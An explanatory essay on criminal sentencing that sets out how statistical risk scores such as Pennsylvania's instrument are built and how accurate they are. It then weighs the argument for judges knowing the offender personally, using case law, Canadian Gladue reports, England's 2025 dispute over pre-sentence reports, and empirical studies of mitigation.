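# Human judgement in sentencing and whether risk scores displace understanding of the offender

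## What a sentencing judge decides and how a risk score is made

At sentencing, a judge decides the punishment of someone who has pleaded guilty or been found guilty. The judge chooses the kind of sentence (a fine, supervision in the community, jail, prison) and its length, usually within limits set by a legislature. To do this, the judge needs to learn about the crime and the person who committed it. Most of this information has always come in words, through a probation officer's report, the lawyers' arguments and whatever the offender says in court. Over the past 25 years, many courts have added a *risk score*, a number or band that gives a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, calculated from recorded facts about that person. The questionnaire, weights and cut-offs that produce the score make up a *risk assessment instrument*.

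Lawyers, statisticians and judges disagree about whether a risk score helps a judge understand an offender or displaces that understanding. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the judge has to decide and how the score is calculated, details that outsiders rarely see.

### From conviction to sentence

The process is broadly the same in the United States, England and Wales, and Canada. After conviction, the judge may ask a probation officer for a *pre-sentence report*, a written account of the offender and the offence (American courts call it a presentence investigation report). The officer interviews the offender, reads the case file and often talks to relatives or employers. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the state agency that drafts guidelines for judges, quoted state court rules that call for enough information about the circumstances of the crime and the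 character of the defendant to help the judge decide on a sentence. The state's Superior Court has held that, on appeal, it should not disturb the discretion of a judge who was fully informed by a report.

Judges don't order a presentence report for every offender. Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 Pennsylvania judges and court officials for *Ghosting the Machine*, and reports that counties vary substantially in how often judges order these reports and in what the reports contain. A judge may therefore have a long written account of one offender's life and none for another who committed much the same crime.

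At the hearing, the prosecutor sets out the harm and the criminal record, and many courts also hear from the victim. The defence lawyer presents *mitigation*, meaning facts about the offence or the offender that favour a lighter sentence, such as a minor part in the crime, an illness, a child at home, or a job the offender has held down since the arrest. Sometimes the two sides have already agreed on a sentence as part of a guilty plea, which leaves the judge much less to decide.

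The offender then has the right to speak to the judge before being sentenced, which is called *allocution*. American federal judges must address the offender personally and invite a statement, and Canadian judges must ask whether the offender has anything to say. In England and Wales, the defence lawyer normally speaks for the offender. Offenders use allocution to apologise, explain themselves or ask for mercy, and occasionally what they say harms their case.

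The judge then announces the sentence and gives reasons, and an appeal court may undo a sentence that lacks them. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 case, State v. Bolstad, in which the Wisconsin Court of Appeals reversed a sentence because the trial judge had not explained it. In particular, the judge had not explicitly considered the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and rehabilitative needs, and the need to protect the public.

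### What a sentence is for

Those Wisconsin considerations conflict because a sentence must serve several purposes at once. One is to give the offender his *desert*, the punishment he deserves for the wrong he did, whatever he may do in future. Another is deterrence, which uses the fear of punishment to discourage crime by the offender or by anyone else who hears of the sentence. Public protection means stopping this offender from committing more crimes, most directly by locking him up. Rehabilitation means changing him so that he no longer wants or needs to commit them. English law adds reparation to victims.

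Of these purposes, a risk score is most relevant to public protection. It has some bearing on rehabilitation, since probation services try to match the intensity of supervision to the risk, but the choice of treatment depends on what is going wrong in the person's life, which a score alone does not show. It is almost no help in deterring other people, because the chance that this man will steal again differs from the chance that his neighbour will be put off stealing. A forecast has no bearing on desert, which concerns the wrong already done.

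Anyone who thinks both desert and prevention matter has to combine them. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the judges' journal *Judicature*, calls the legal scholar Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism" the most influential attempt to do so. In Morris's view, desert limits how severe a sentence can be, and a judge may consider risk within that limit. If a particular burglary deserves at most four years, a judge could give probation to a burglar who is unlikely to reoffend and three years to one who probably will, but could not give anyone six years, however dangerous. According to the article, most schemes that use risk scores in sentencing adopt some version of this theory.

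### How scores reached American courtrooms

For much of the twentieth century, American judges chose sentences from very wide ranges, and parole boards later decided how much of a prison term the offender served. This system suited *individualised sentencing*, which fixes a sentence by the particular offence and offender rather than by category alone, but it also meant that similar offenders could receive very different terms. Several states adopted sentencing guidelines from around 1980, and the federal government followed in 1987. A typical guideline is a grid that gives a recommended range for each combination of offence seriousness and prior record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory, and many state guidelines are advisory too.

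Risk scores came later, in large part because prisons were crowded. Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994 and expected violent offenders to stay in prison longer. To make room, the legislature told a new sentencing commission to build an instrument that would identify the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders, so that judges could consider alternatives for them, according to *Assessing Risk*. Virginia adopted the instrument statewide in 2002. Pennsylvania had similar motives. The Marshall Project's *The New Science of Sentencing* (2015) reported that the state had roughly 50,000 prisoners, about 2,000 more than it had permanent beds for, and spent $2 billion a year on corrections. Legislators had ordered a sentencing instrument in 2010. According to the Associated Press's *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019), the state's sentencing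 commission published five proposals and approved the last by seven votes to two.

By then the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, had backed the idea. In 2017 it revised its Model Penal Code to urge states to build instruments that identify offenders of unusually low risk, for whom a judge could choose a community sentence or a shorter prison term.

### Building an instrument

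The designers of a risk score start by choosing an outcome to predict. Many crimes never come to light, so studies of *recidivism* (reoffending) rely on records of rearrest, reconviction or return to prison. The choice of record changes what a score means. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's 2018 draft counted any rearrest within three years, along with returns to prison for technical violations such as breaking a parole condition. The commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) dropped technical violations and counted a rearrest only if it led to a conviction. Pruss traces the change to public testimony that arrests are a poor guide to actual crime and that racial profiling by police distorts them. Neither version counted crimes outside the state.

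The designers then need past cases, old enough for the outcome to have shown itself. Pennsylvania's commission took 131,055 offenders whom the state's courts had sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It checked which recorded facts went together with reoffending, first singly and then in combination. The usual method for the combined step, and the one the commission used, is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

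log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of reoffending, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Each x is a recorded fact, for instance 1 if the offender has a juvenile record and 0 if not. Each b is the weight that best fits the past cases with the other facts held constant. Facts that add nothing to the prediction are dropped. Those that remain must come before the outcome and correlate with it, but they need not cause anyone to reoffend.

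Seven facts remained in Pennsylvania's risk score: the offender's age, gender, number of prior convictions, types of prior offence and type of current offence, whether he has more than one current conviction, and whether a juvenile court ever found against him.

Most designers then convert the weights to small whole numbers, because a clerk cannot easily add up logarithms. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on prediction in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) say that the designers of one widely used bail instrument appear to have rounded the odds ratio for each fact to the nearest integer. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the outcome are when the fact is present. Rounding makes the score somewhat less precise but lets anyone check it by hand.

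The last step is to divide the range of total scores into bands, and statistics alone cannot settle where the dividing lines go. Virginia set its cut-off so that a quarter of the prison-bound group would fall below it. Pennsylvania's commission at first drew its lines one standard deviation above and below the average, which put about 16% of offenders in each of the low and high bands. A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewing the scale at the commission's request, thought its predictions of high risk were wrong too often and advised raising the threshold from 10 points to 12. The commission worried that this would shrink the high band to under 5% of offenders but voted for it, so the same score of 11 no longer counted as high risk.

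### Pennsylvania's eighteen points

Pennsylvania's scale runs from 0 to 18. Pruss reports that an offender under 21 receives 5 points for age and one over 49 receives none. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing gives men 1 point and women 0. The other 12 points are for the five facts about record and current charges. A total below 5 is low risk, 5 to 11 is "typical", and 12 or more is high.

Take four people with the same record and the same charges, and suppose those earn each of them either 3 points or 6.

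| Offender | Points for age and gender | Total if record and charges add 3 | Total if they add 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 20 | 6 | 9 (typical) | 12 (high) |
| Woman of 20 | 5 | 8 (typical) | 11 (typical) |
| Man of 55 | 1 | 4 (low) | 7 (typical) |
| Woman of 55 | 0 | 3 (low) | 6 (typical) |

Under this scoring, nobody under 21 can be rated low risk, even with a clean record, because the points for age alone exceed the low-risk limit. A woman over 49 can be rated high risk only if she receives all twelve remaining points.

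The point for being male drew constitutional objections, and the commission considered removing it but kept it. Men in its data reoffended more than women (35% against 26%). Removing the point and shifting the bands to match would have lowered the share of women in the low band from 30.5% to 17.3% and raised the share in the high band from 7.9% to 14%, without changing men's results.

The judge receives none of these numbers. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, the sentencing form carries the same note, "Additional Information Recommended", for offenders in the low and high bands. The note prompts the judge to order a pre-sentence report or something like it, so the score's official function in this state is to get the judge to read more about the person. Pruss found that most judges ignore the note. The commission expected about 18% of offenders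 to fall in the low band and 4% in the high one, so an offender with the note is more than four times as likely to be low risk as high risk, which a judge could easily fail to guess. The scheme does not cover sentences negotiated by the lawyers, or cases in which drink-driving is the most serious offence.

Other instruments work on the same principle with different numbers. The federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male PATTERN Form* is used to score people already in prison, and the score affects their access to programmes and early release. It gives a man aged 26 to 29 28 points for age, and 16 more if his criminal history falls in a middling category. If everything else on the form scores zero, he has 44 points, which the Bureau's *FSA Cut Points* class as high risk. If only his age were different, he would have 37 points at 35, which is medium risk, and 23 at 52, which is low risk.

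### What goes in and what stays out

Criminal record and age are the standard inputs to a risk score. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared thirteen instruments and found that most also draw on other parts of a person's life, such as money, housing, schooling and work, family and friends, mental health, and alcohol or drug use. Virginia's worksheet for larceny is among the shortest, with five items: age, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult imprisonment, and whether the offender was on probation or under some similar restraint at the time. COMPAS, a commercial instrument that several American states have used, is among the longest, with 137 variables from a questionnaire.

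Even a long questionnaire leaves out most of what a defence lawyer would talk about. Pennsylvania's seven facts include nothing about why the offender did it, how large a part he played, what the victim suffered, whether he is sorry, who depends on him, or what he has done since his arrest. A tool with an employment item can record that a man is out of work without recording that he left his job to nurse his mother. The facts a tool does use count only as predictors. Points for the current offence depend on how often people convicted of that type of offence reoffend, so a terrible crime that people seldom repeat could add less to a score than a petty one they often repeat.

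*Private information* is what the judge can see or hear about a case but the instrument does not record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. They distinguish it from cues that reach the judge in the same way but carry little or no information, such as the offender's demeanour and the judge's own tiredness. In a courtroom the judge receives both together, and remorse in particular is hard to tell from a good performance of it.

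### Sums, mostly, and not machine learning

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most of the risk instruments in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas, though news stories often call them artificial intelligence. Even COMPAS, whose owner keeps much of its method secret, seems to be such a formula. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) reports that, according to the company's documentation, the answers are used to calculate a set of subscales, which a linear formula combines with the person's current age and age at first offence. The company then converts the result to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

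Risk scores rarely use machine learning, in which a computer searches for complicated patterns that nobody specified in advance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example, a system that Pennsylvania's parole board has used. Such methods do best on rich data like images or text, and they suggest that a handful of facts about age and convictions may hold few patterns that a simple sum would miss. Studies comparing the two approaches on crime data have produced mixed results.

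### How accurate the scores are

The share of predictions that come true can be a very misleading measure of accuracy. Pennsylvania's commission once planned a second scale, for crimes against a person. Slightly under 5% of offenders went on to commit such a crime, so a scale that labelled everybody safe would have been right about 95% of the time while identifying none of them. The commission dropped the planned scale because its warnings were so often false.

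Researchers mostly report the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the instrument gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would yield 0.5, and a perfect instrument would yield 1. The AUC measures only how well the instrument ranks people, so halving every probability it produced would leave the AUC unchanged.

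The AUC does not measure *calibration*. An instrument is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending do reoffend, and likewise at 30% or 60%. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This is a serious gap for sentencing, because a judge who reads "high risk" needs to know how likely the offender is to reoffend.

The same review collects the main findings on AUC. In 2022 Seena Fazel and colleagues examined studies of nine sentencing instruments and found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. The range in studies of more than 500 people was 0.57 to 0.75, which is the better guide because small samples can produce extreme results by chance. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.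 Six bail instruments, which predict what a defendant will do before trial, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing has published results that show what figures of around 0.7 mean in practice. The results cover 45,852 people, in two nearly equal groups of lower and higher scorers.

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 19,431 | 3,507 | 22,938 |
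| Higher scores | 10,967 | 11,947 | 22,914 |

Treating this as a score with only two values gives an AUC of about 0.71. About 34% of the whole sample reoffended, with rates of 15% among the lower scorers and 52% among the higher scorers. The score does separate people, but predicting that every higher scorer would reoffend would have been wrong nearly half the time. The Carnegie Mellon students concluded that the commission should use only the low-risk end. The commission replied that 77% of those who reoffended had come from the higher group, and that high-risk predictions will always look worse when most people do not reoffend. Its arithmetic is right, but the 77% can only be calculated once it is known who reoffended. A judge has the score and doesn't yet know whether the person will reoffend, so the 52% is the relevant number at sentencing.

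### Which instruments are in use

Each US state sets its own rules for risk tools, and a tool used prominently at one stage of a case may not be used at another. Pennsylvania's instrument took effect on 1 July 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page, and was still in the state's code in late 2024. Virginia's worksheets for drug and property offenders, which its commission revised in 2012, are the longest-running statewide example at sentencing. In Wisconsin, judges receive COMPAS scores in pre-sentence reports, a practice the state's Supreme Court allowed with conditions in State v. Loomis (2016).

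The Public Safety Assessment, used in bail decisions, perhaps reaches more American judges than any other instrument. It combines age with eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that dozens of jurisdictions give it to judges. Other instruments are used after sentencing, and Nguyen and colleagues found several written into state regulations. Oregon screens people entering probation with a very short tool, then assesses those at medium or high risk with the longer Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, which covers eight areas of life, including work, family, companions and attitudes. Oregon also uses a separate instrument, Static-99R, for men on its sex-offender register. California has its own scale for people leaving prison on parole.

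Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used a single national system, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), since the early 2000s. It estimates the likelihood of reconviction and the risk of serious harm, and records the problems behind the offending. Much of it consists of an officer's own ratings, entered through drop-down menus, so it mixes statistical prediction with professional judgement. A sentencing judge normally sees the results in the pre-sentence report, alongside the officer's account of the person.

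The psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed the Level of Service family of instruments in Canada, and it is now one of the most widely used in the world. Provincial probation services use versions of it, and as in England, the result can reach a judge through the pre-sentence report. Canada's federal authorities developed a separate scale, the Statistical Information on Recidivism score, to inform parole decisions.

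## The case for sentencing by knowledge of the person

Defenders of individualised sentencing hold that a sentence is something one person does to another, and that the person imposing it should know the person receiving it. They can accept that a forecast of reoffending is useful, but they think it leaves out most of what a judge needs. The best-known statement of the idea is in Koon v. United States (1996), where the US Supreme Court praised a tradition of judges who "consider every convicted person as an individual". Rosenberg (2022), writing as a serving federal judge in *Conversations of a Lifetime*, draws on experience to argue that an offender who speaks in court makes his circumstances vivid in a way that a probation officer's written report can't.

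"Knowing the person" covers several things, and a risk score competes with only some of them. A judge may learn facts that reduce blame or suggest which sentence will work, and she may find a reason for mercy. The offender may also leave court feeling that somebody listened.

### What there is to learn

Blame is the most familiar of these. In January 2018 Brent Richards robbed a Pittsburgh bank of more than $10,000, using a BB gun that the tellers took for a real one. It was his second bank robbery. The federal guidelines recommended 84 to 105 months in prison, and the prosecutor asked for a sentence in that range. Meixner (2025), in *Equality in Sentencing Mitigation*, reports that the defence lawyer told the judge Richards had been beaten as a child, had hidden under a bed while adults smoked crack a few feet away, and had helped his mother unload the goods she had shoplifted. He had later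 used 20 bags of heroin a day and had post-traumatic stress disorder. The judge gave him 54 months.

Meixner points out that nobody can know how much of that reduction came from the life story. The reasoning behind such reductions is that a man who had every chance to live differently deserves more blame than one who had very little chance. But many risk assessment instruments count drug use, which tends to raise an addict's score. So the same addiction can make Richards look less blameworthy to the judge while also raising his risk score. Similarly, an 18-year-old whom older friends talked into a burglary is less to blame than they are, but in Pennsylvania he gets the maximum risk points for his age.

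What sentence will work is a question about the future. Jason Pepper was 25, unemployed, addicted to drugs and estranged from his family when a federal court in Iowa sentenced him in 2004 for his part in a methamphetamine conspiracy. The guidelines recommended 97 to 121 months. Judge Mark Bennett gave him 24, in part because he had helped investigators. Prosecutors appealed, and Pepper finished his sentence while the litigation continued. When a different judge resentenced him in 2009, he had been off drugs for nearly five years. He had earned high grades at college, his employer had named him "associate of the year", and he had married and was supporting his wife's daughter. The appeal court had ruled that none of this could count in his favour, and the new judge imposed 65 months. In *Pepper v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling and described his conduct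 since the first sentence as perhaps the best available guide to what he now needed.

Pennsylvania's seven facts would have shown almost nothing of this change except that Pepper was five years older. Whether such knowledge improves judges' forecasts is disputed, and a judge can be moved by a recovery without predicting any more accurately. But the claim here goes a little beyond prediction, because a judge also has to ask what prison would do to Pepper's college course, job and marriage.

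Mercy is different from reduced blame, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a 60-year-old bookkeeper has stolen from her employer for years out of greed, and nothing in her past excuses it. She is nursing her husband, who has about four months to live. A judge may suspend her prison term without thinking that she deserves less punishment or is less likely to steal again. The judge withholds some deserved punishment because of what it would do to the couple now. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that such mercy is central to a humane legal system and that no machine could supply it, even in principle.

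A programmer could write a rule that shortens sentences for people who care for the dying, but the result might not be mercy, since everyone who met the conditions could demand a shorter sentence as a right. Defenders of mercy face the problem that its freedom from rules also makes it unequal. Another bookkeeper with a dying husband might meet a sterner judge and go to prison.

Finally, defendants can value being heard. A man facing a mandatory five years cannot shorten his term by anything he says, but he can tell the judge how he came to commit the crime, and the judge can respond to what he said. Many federal judges see value in such an exchange. Bennett, the judge who first sentenced Pepper, and the law professor Ira Robbins surveyed all federal district judges about allocution and received just over 500 replies. Federal Tax Crimes' *Excellent Article on Federal Judges' Views of Allocutions*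 (2014) reproduces many of their figures. About 86% of the judges thought that allocution served important purposes even when it did not affect the sentence. Asked to name one, 41% said that it let the defendant take part and speak, while only 14% mentioned a better understanding of the defendant.

Burger-Caplan (2024) interviewed defendants about their allocutions for *Time of Desperation*. Allocution is the only time many defendants address the court, because they have pleaded guilty or did not testify. He compared two views of what it is for, that it humanises the defendant and that it wins a lighter sentence, and concluded that the defendants' own accounts fitted the second better. Being heard still has value. In a survey of Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more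 willing to obey the law, and that a chance to give their side was part of what they meant by fairness. But judges may overrate the value of a hearing to defendants who mainly want to be released.

### What American law requires

The legal tradition of individualized sentencing is older than the federal guidelines, and its founding case shows that considering the individual can lead to a harsher sentence. A New York jury convicted Williams of a murder committed during a burglary and recommended life imprisonment. The judge sentenced him to death after reading a probation report that linked him to thirty other burglaries, none of which he had been convicted of, and attributed to him "a morbid sexuality".

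Williams objected that he had never been able to question the people who supplied the information in his probation report, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *Williams v. New York* (1949). The majority reasoned that a trial has strict rules of evidence because it settles one narrow question, while a sentencing judge needs the fullest possible information about the defendant's life. Punishment, they wrote, "should fit the offender and not merely the crime". They described probation officers as trained to help offenders, and thought that careful study of offenders' lives had allowed courts to punish many of them less severely. Justice Frank Murphy agreed that probation reports were generally valuable but dissented because this one consisted almost entirely of material that no jury could have heard. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Court limited judges' discretion slightly,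 ruling that they may not impose a death sentence based on secret information that the defendant has had no chance to deny or explain.

Williams was a capital case, but its reasoning applied to every sentence. It permitted judges to consider the whole person without requiring them to. The cases that require it date from the 1970s and apply only to the death penalty.

In Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), the Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had stayed in the car during a shop robbery in which an accomplice killed the cashier. He said the accomplice had hit him and threatened to kill him if he didn't come along. Under North Carolina's law, none of that could affect his punishment once the jury had convicted him. The leading opinion objected that such a law treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". Two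 years later, in Lockett v. Ohio, the Court considered a statute that allowed only three kinds of mitigation. Sandra Lockett, who was 21, had waited in the getaway car while her companions robbed a pawnshop and one of them shot the owner. Her age, her minor part and a psychologist's favourable view of her prospects did not satisfy any of the three categories, and the judge said he had no alternative to a death sentence. The Court's leading opinion held that the sentencer in a capital case must be free to consider anything the defence puts forward about the defendant's character or record, or the circumstances of the offence.

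The same opinions, however, described individual treatment outside capital cases as good policy, not a constitutional requirement. The Court confirmed this in Harmelin v. Michigan (1991), when it upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine. In Miller v. Alabama (2012), it barred mandatory life without parole for offenders under 18, but mandatory minimum terms for adults remain lawful.

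Pepper won his non-capital case under statutes. Congress has barred limits on the information about a convicted person's background, character and conduct that a federal court may consider, and it requires judges to take account of the defendant's "history and characteristics". The majority still quoted Williams at length. A commentary from Marquette University Law School calls this opening rhetoric the most remarkable part of the decision and notes that Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in part, complained that it was a hymn of praise to the old discretionary system. For most American offenders, then, the right to be considered individually by a judge rests on ordinary legislation, so a legislature can take it away.

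### Calculation before risk scores

Congress had already taken away much of judges' discretion to sentence by knowledge of the person in the 1980s. *Fear of Judging* (1998), by the law professor Kate Stith and the federal appeals judge José Cabranes, remains the fullest account of what was lost. It criticises the federal sentencing guidelines, which were then binding and used a grid of 258 boxes, one for each pairing of 43 offence levels with six categories of criminal history.

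Stith and Cabranes saw sentencing as a moral act in which a judge faced an offender, weighed what he had done and who he was, and took responsibility for condemning him. They argued that the guidelines had turned the hearing into a dispute about drug weights and sums of money. A judge who felt that the guideline sentence was wrong for a particular person had few lawful ways to depart from it. They wanted guidelines to offer guidance, and appeal courts to develop principles case by case. They did not want to restore the old system, in which no higher court would ask why a judge had chosen a particular term.

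The details of the rules support them. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, told judges that education, family responsibilities and past good works were not ordinarily relevant to sentencing outside the range, and that "lack of guidance as a youth" was not relevant at all. Meixner reports that the commission deleted these instructions only in 2025, twenty years after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Bennett, who had to work within the guidelines, attacked them after he retired in *A Judge's Personal Sentencing Journey* by telling the stories of people he had sentenced.

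Reformers had a serious reason for wanting guidelines, because judges do not sympathise equally with all offenders. In the early 1970s Marvin Frankel, himself a federal judge, complained that his colleagues held enormous power over offenders and that nobody could expect them to use it evenly. A judge who sentences by knowledge of the person may well know some kinds of people better than others. Anyone defending individualised sentencing has to answer Frankel's complaint, and stories of one judge's compassion are not enough, because an offender in another courtroom may have received none.

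The argument in *Fear of Judging* may apply only partly to risk scores. The guideline calculation displaced moral judgement because the law made it binding. Judges who receive a risk score remain free to ignore it, and in Pennsylvania most do. Stith and Cabranes give a good reason to fear a compulsory number, but their book can't settle whether an optional one has a similar effect, because that depends on how judges behave.

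### A judge who could be judged

Another argument for human judgement would hold even if machines made better decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves, which they call role-reversibility. Someone who could in principle be the defendant decides with the thought "there but for the grace of God" in mind, and punishment becomes something that citizens do to one another under laws that bind them all. They conclude that courts will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury.

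The argument fits jurors better than judges. A federal judge with a job for life is unlikely to end up selling cocaine on the street, and may find it hard to imagine doing so. Still, the judge lives under the same criminal law and can suffer in prison like anybody else, which may be all the argument needs. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a different objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He treats role-reversibility as a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and suggests that a system of AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. This seems right if the point of role-reversibility is, say, to produce restraint, because there are other ways to do that. The objection is weaker if the point is self-government itself, because no quality of the outcome could substitute for it.

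The role-reversibility argument is about who decides. A human judge who reads a risk score can still change places with the defendant, so the argument gives no reason to keep scores out of court unless the judge in practice hands over the decision.

There is a small piece of evidence that facing a defendant in person can affect a judge. Simple Justice's *In The Defendant's Own Words (Update)* (2014) quotes Richard Kopf, a federal judge, who admitted that he would sometimes take off his glasses when a defendant was begging in terror. He kept looking at the defendant's eyes, but the face became a blur. Kopf called this cowardly and said that it helped him through the nights that followed. A judge reading a spreadsheet doesn't need to protect himself in this way. But Kopf's admission also shows that a judge can avoid seeing a defendant clearly even from a few feet away.

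### Reports built for the purpose

Some countries have tried to make sure that judges learn certain things about offenders, and Canada has gone furthest. In 1996 its Parliament told judges to consider every reasonable alternative to prison, with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders. The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this provision in R. v. Gladue (1999). Jamie Gladue, a young Cree woman, had killed her partner in a quarrel over an affair and pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The trial judge thought the provision did not help her because she lived in a town rather than an Aboriginal community.

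The Supreme Court called that a mistake, though it left her three-year sentence in place. It held that a judge must consider background factors that may have helped bring an Indigenous offender before the court, such as poverty, family breakdown and the effects of colonial policy. The judge must also consider which kinds of sentence suit the offender's heritage and community. In R. v. Ipeelee (2012), the Court added that offenders do not have to prove that this history caused the crime.

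Judges need information to do any of this, so the case led to a new kind of document, the *Gladue report*. Its writer interviews the offender, relatives and members of the community, and often asks who in the past several generations went to a residential school and what happened there. The report also sets out local alternatives to prison. Aboriginal Legal Services, an organisation in Toronto, began to produce these reports in the early 2000s. Elsewhere they have not always been available, and some judges get only a few extra paragraphs in an ordinary pre-sentence report.

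If the aim was to put fewer Indigenous people in prison, it has not been met so far. When the Court decided Gladue, Indigenous people made up about 12% of Canada's federal prisoners. They now make up around a third, though only about one in twenty of the population. This doesn't prove that Gladue reports have no effect on the people who get them. Policing, bail and poverty all shape the prison population, and the share might have been higher without the reports. But it does suggest that telling judges more about offenders is a weak remedy for causes outside the courtroom.

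England and Wales had a political fight in 2025 over which offenders should get a pre-sentence report. Courts there must obtain one before imposing prison or a community sentence, unless they consider it unnecessary. The number of reports had fallen sharply over the previous decade. In March the Sentencing Council, the independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a revised guideline listing offenders for whom a report would normally be necessary. The list included young adults, women, pregnant offenders, people who care for dependent relatives, and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

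Robert Jenrick, the opposition's justice spokesman, called this "two-tier justice". The Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, agreed that the guideline violated equality before the law and asked the Council to reconsider. The Council refused at first, arguing that a report only gives the judge information, that the judge remains free to pass any sentence, and that fuller information made sense given unexplained differences in sentencing between ethnic groups. It suspended the guideline the day before it was due to take effect, once it was clear that the government would legislate. The Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act became law in June. It bars the Council from basing guidance about reports on personal characteristics such as race, religion or cultural background, but judges may still order a report on anyone.

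The Council was right that getting a report is not the same as getting a lighter sentence. But its critics also had a point, because few people would have cared who got a report if they thought reports made no difference to sentences.

### Whether the knowledge changes sentences

Meixner has some of the best evidence on this, at least for American federal courts. He took 302 cases from across the country, leaving out illegal re-entry cases, in which judges have little discretion. He counted the words each defence lawyer's written argument devoted to different kinds of mitigation. He compared every sentence with the middle of its guideline range, and controlled for the type of crime, criminal record, age, gender and whether the defendant was in jail before sentencing.

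An extra 1,000 words about the defendant's personal circumstances went with a sentence about 13% lower, measured against the middle of the range. For the average case in his sample that would be roughly 16 months. Extra words about the offence, which in Meixner's scheme include expressions of remorse, made no detectable difference when he lumped them all together. The results for particular subjects, some personal and some about the offence, varied a good deal:

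| Subject of an extra 1,000 words | Predicted change in sentence |
|---|---|
| Hardship the sentence would cause, such as deportation or a child without a carer | 41% lower |
| Illness or addiction, with supporting evidence | 17.5% lower |
| Good character | 12% lower |
| A traumatic past | 10% lower, but possibly chance |
| Playing down the harm to victims | 16% higher |
| Remorse, with nothing to support it | 54% higher |

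Few lawyers would write 1,000 words of bare apology, so the last figure shouldn't be taken literally. Interestingly, hardship ranks first. Many hardship arguments don't concern blame or future crime, and look like what this section has called mercy.

Meixner cautions that these are correlations. Lawyers write more when a client's life gives them more to write about, so the word count may partly measure how bad the life was. That would still fit the theory, since judges would be responding to the life. It would be more of a problem if the lawyers who write long arguments are also better at the rest of their work. The Yale law professor Miriam Gohara reports that clients of her clinic, which prepares detailed life histories, received sentences averaging five years below the guideline range and more than 18 months below what prosecutors had asked for. This is encouraging, but there is no comparison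 group, so the effect of the life histories can't be separated from the advantage of having a determined team of lawyers and students.

In the 1960s Robert Carter and Leslie Wilkins found that federal judges in northern California followed more than nine in ten of probation officers' recommendations for probation. That rate of agreement can't show whether the officers' reports persuaded the judges or the officers had learned what the judges liked.

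Allocution appears to matter less than written mitigation. In the survey by Bennett and Robbins, more than 80% of judges called it important to some degree to the final sentence, but only 5% called it extremely important. Their answers about how often it changed a sentence suggested a modest effect, and none said it always did. When it did, the new sentence was usually lower and within the guideline range. When asked whose words influenced them most, 48% of judges chose the defence lawyer, 30% the defendant and 22% the prosecutor.

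The judges said that genuine remorse impressed them most, and that a defendant explaining how he had been a victim of circumstance was among the things that impressed them least. The second response fits poorly with the argument that knowing an offender's history helps a judge assess blame. Richards's childhood seems to have helped him when a lawyer presented it with interviews and medical evidence, but the same story might have sounded like an excuse if he had told it himself. Judges also have no reliable way to recognise remorse. Bennett and Robbins cite research in which judges detected deceit only slightly more often than chance. If that holds in court, some of what judges take for knowledge of the person is a reaction to a performance, and inarticulate offenders will be punished more harshly as a result.

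### How much judges really learn

An obvious objection is that this is sentencing at its best, and most offenders get a much less thorough hearing. Torrence Triplett, who sold small amounts of cocaine in Denver, had a history somewhat like Richards's. He grew up in a dangerous part of St. Louis, joined a gang as a child, became addicted to drugs and lost his mother to cancer. His court-appointed lawyer covered this briefly and argued mainly that a long sentence would not benefit society. The guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months, and the judge gave him 41.

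Meixner's wider figures suggest that the difference between the two men's lawyers was part of a pattern. Private lawyers appointed by the court for poor defendants, as Triplett's was, handled more than a third of the cases and presented far less mitigation than federal public defenders or lawyers hired by defendants. Some public defenders wrote a great deal and others very little. Lawyers also presented less for clients who were in jail before sentencing, presumably because those clients couldn't easily collect records or find witnesses. In his sample, 77% of Black defendants and 78% of Hispanic defendants were in jail at that stage, compared with 55% of white defendants.

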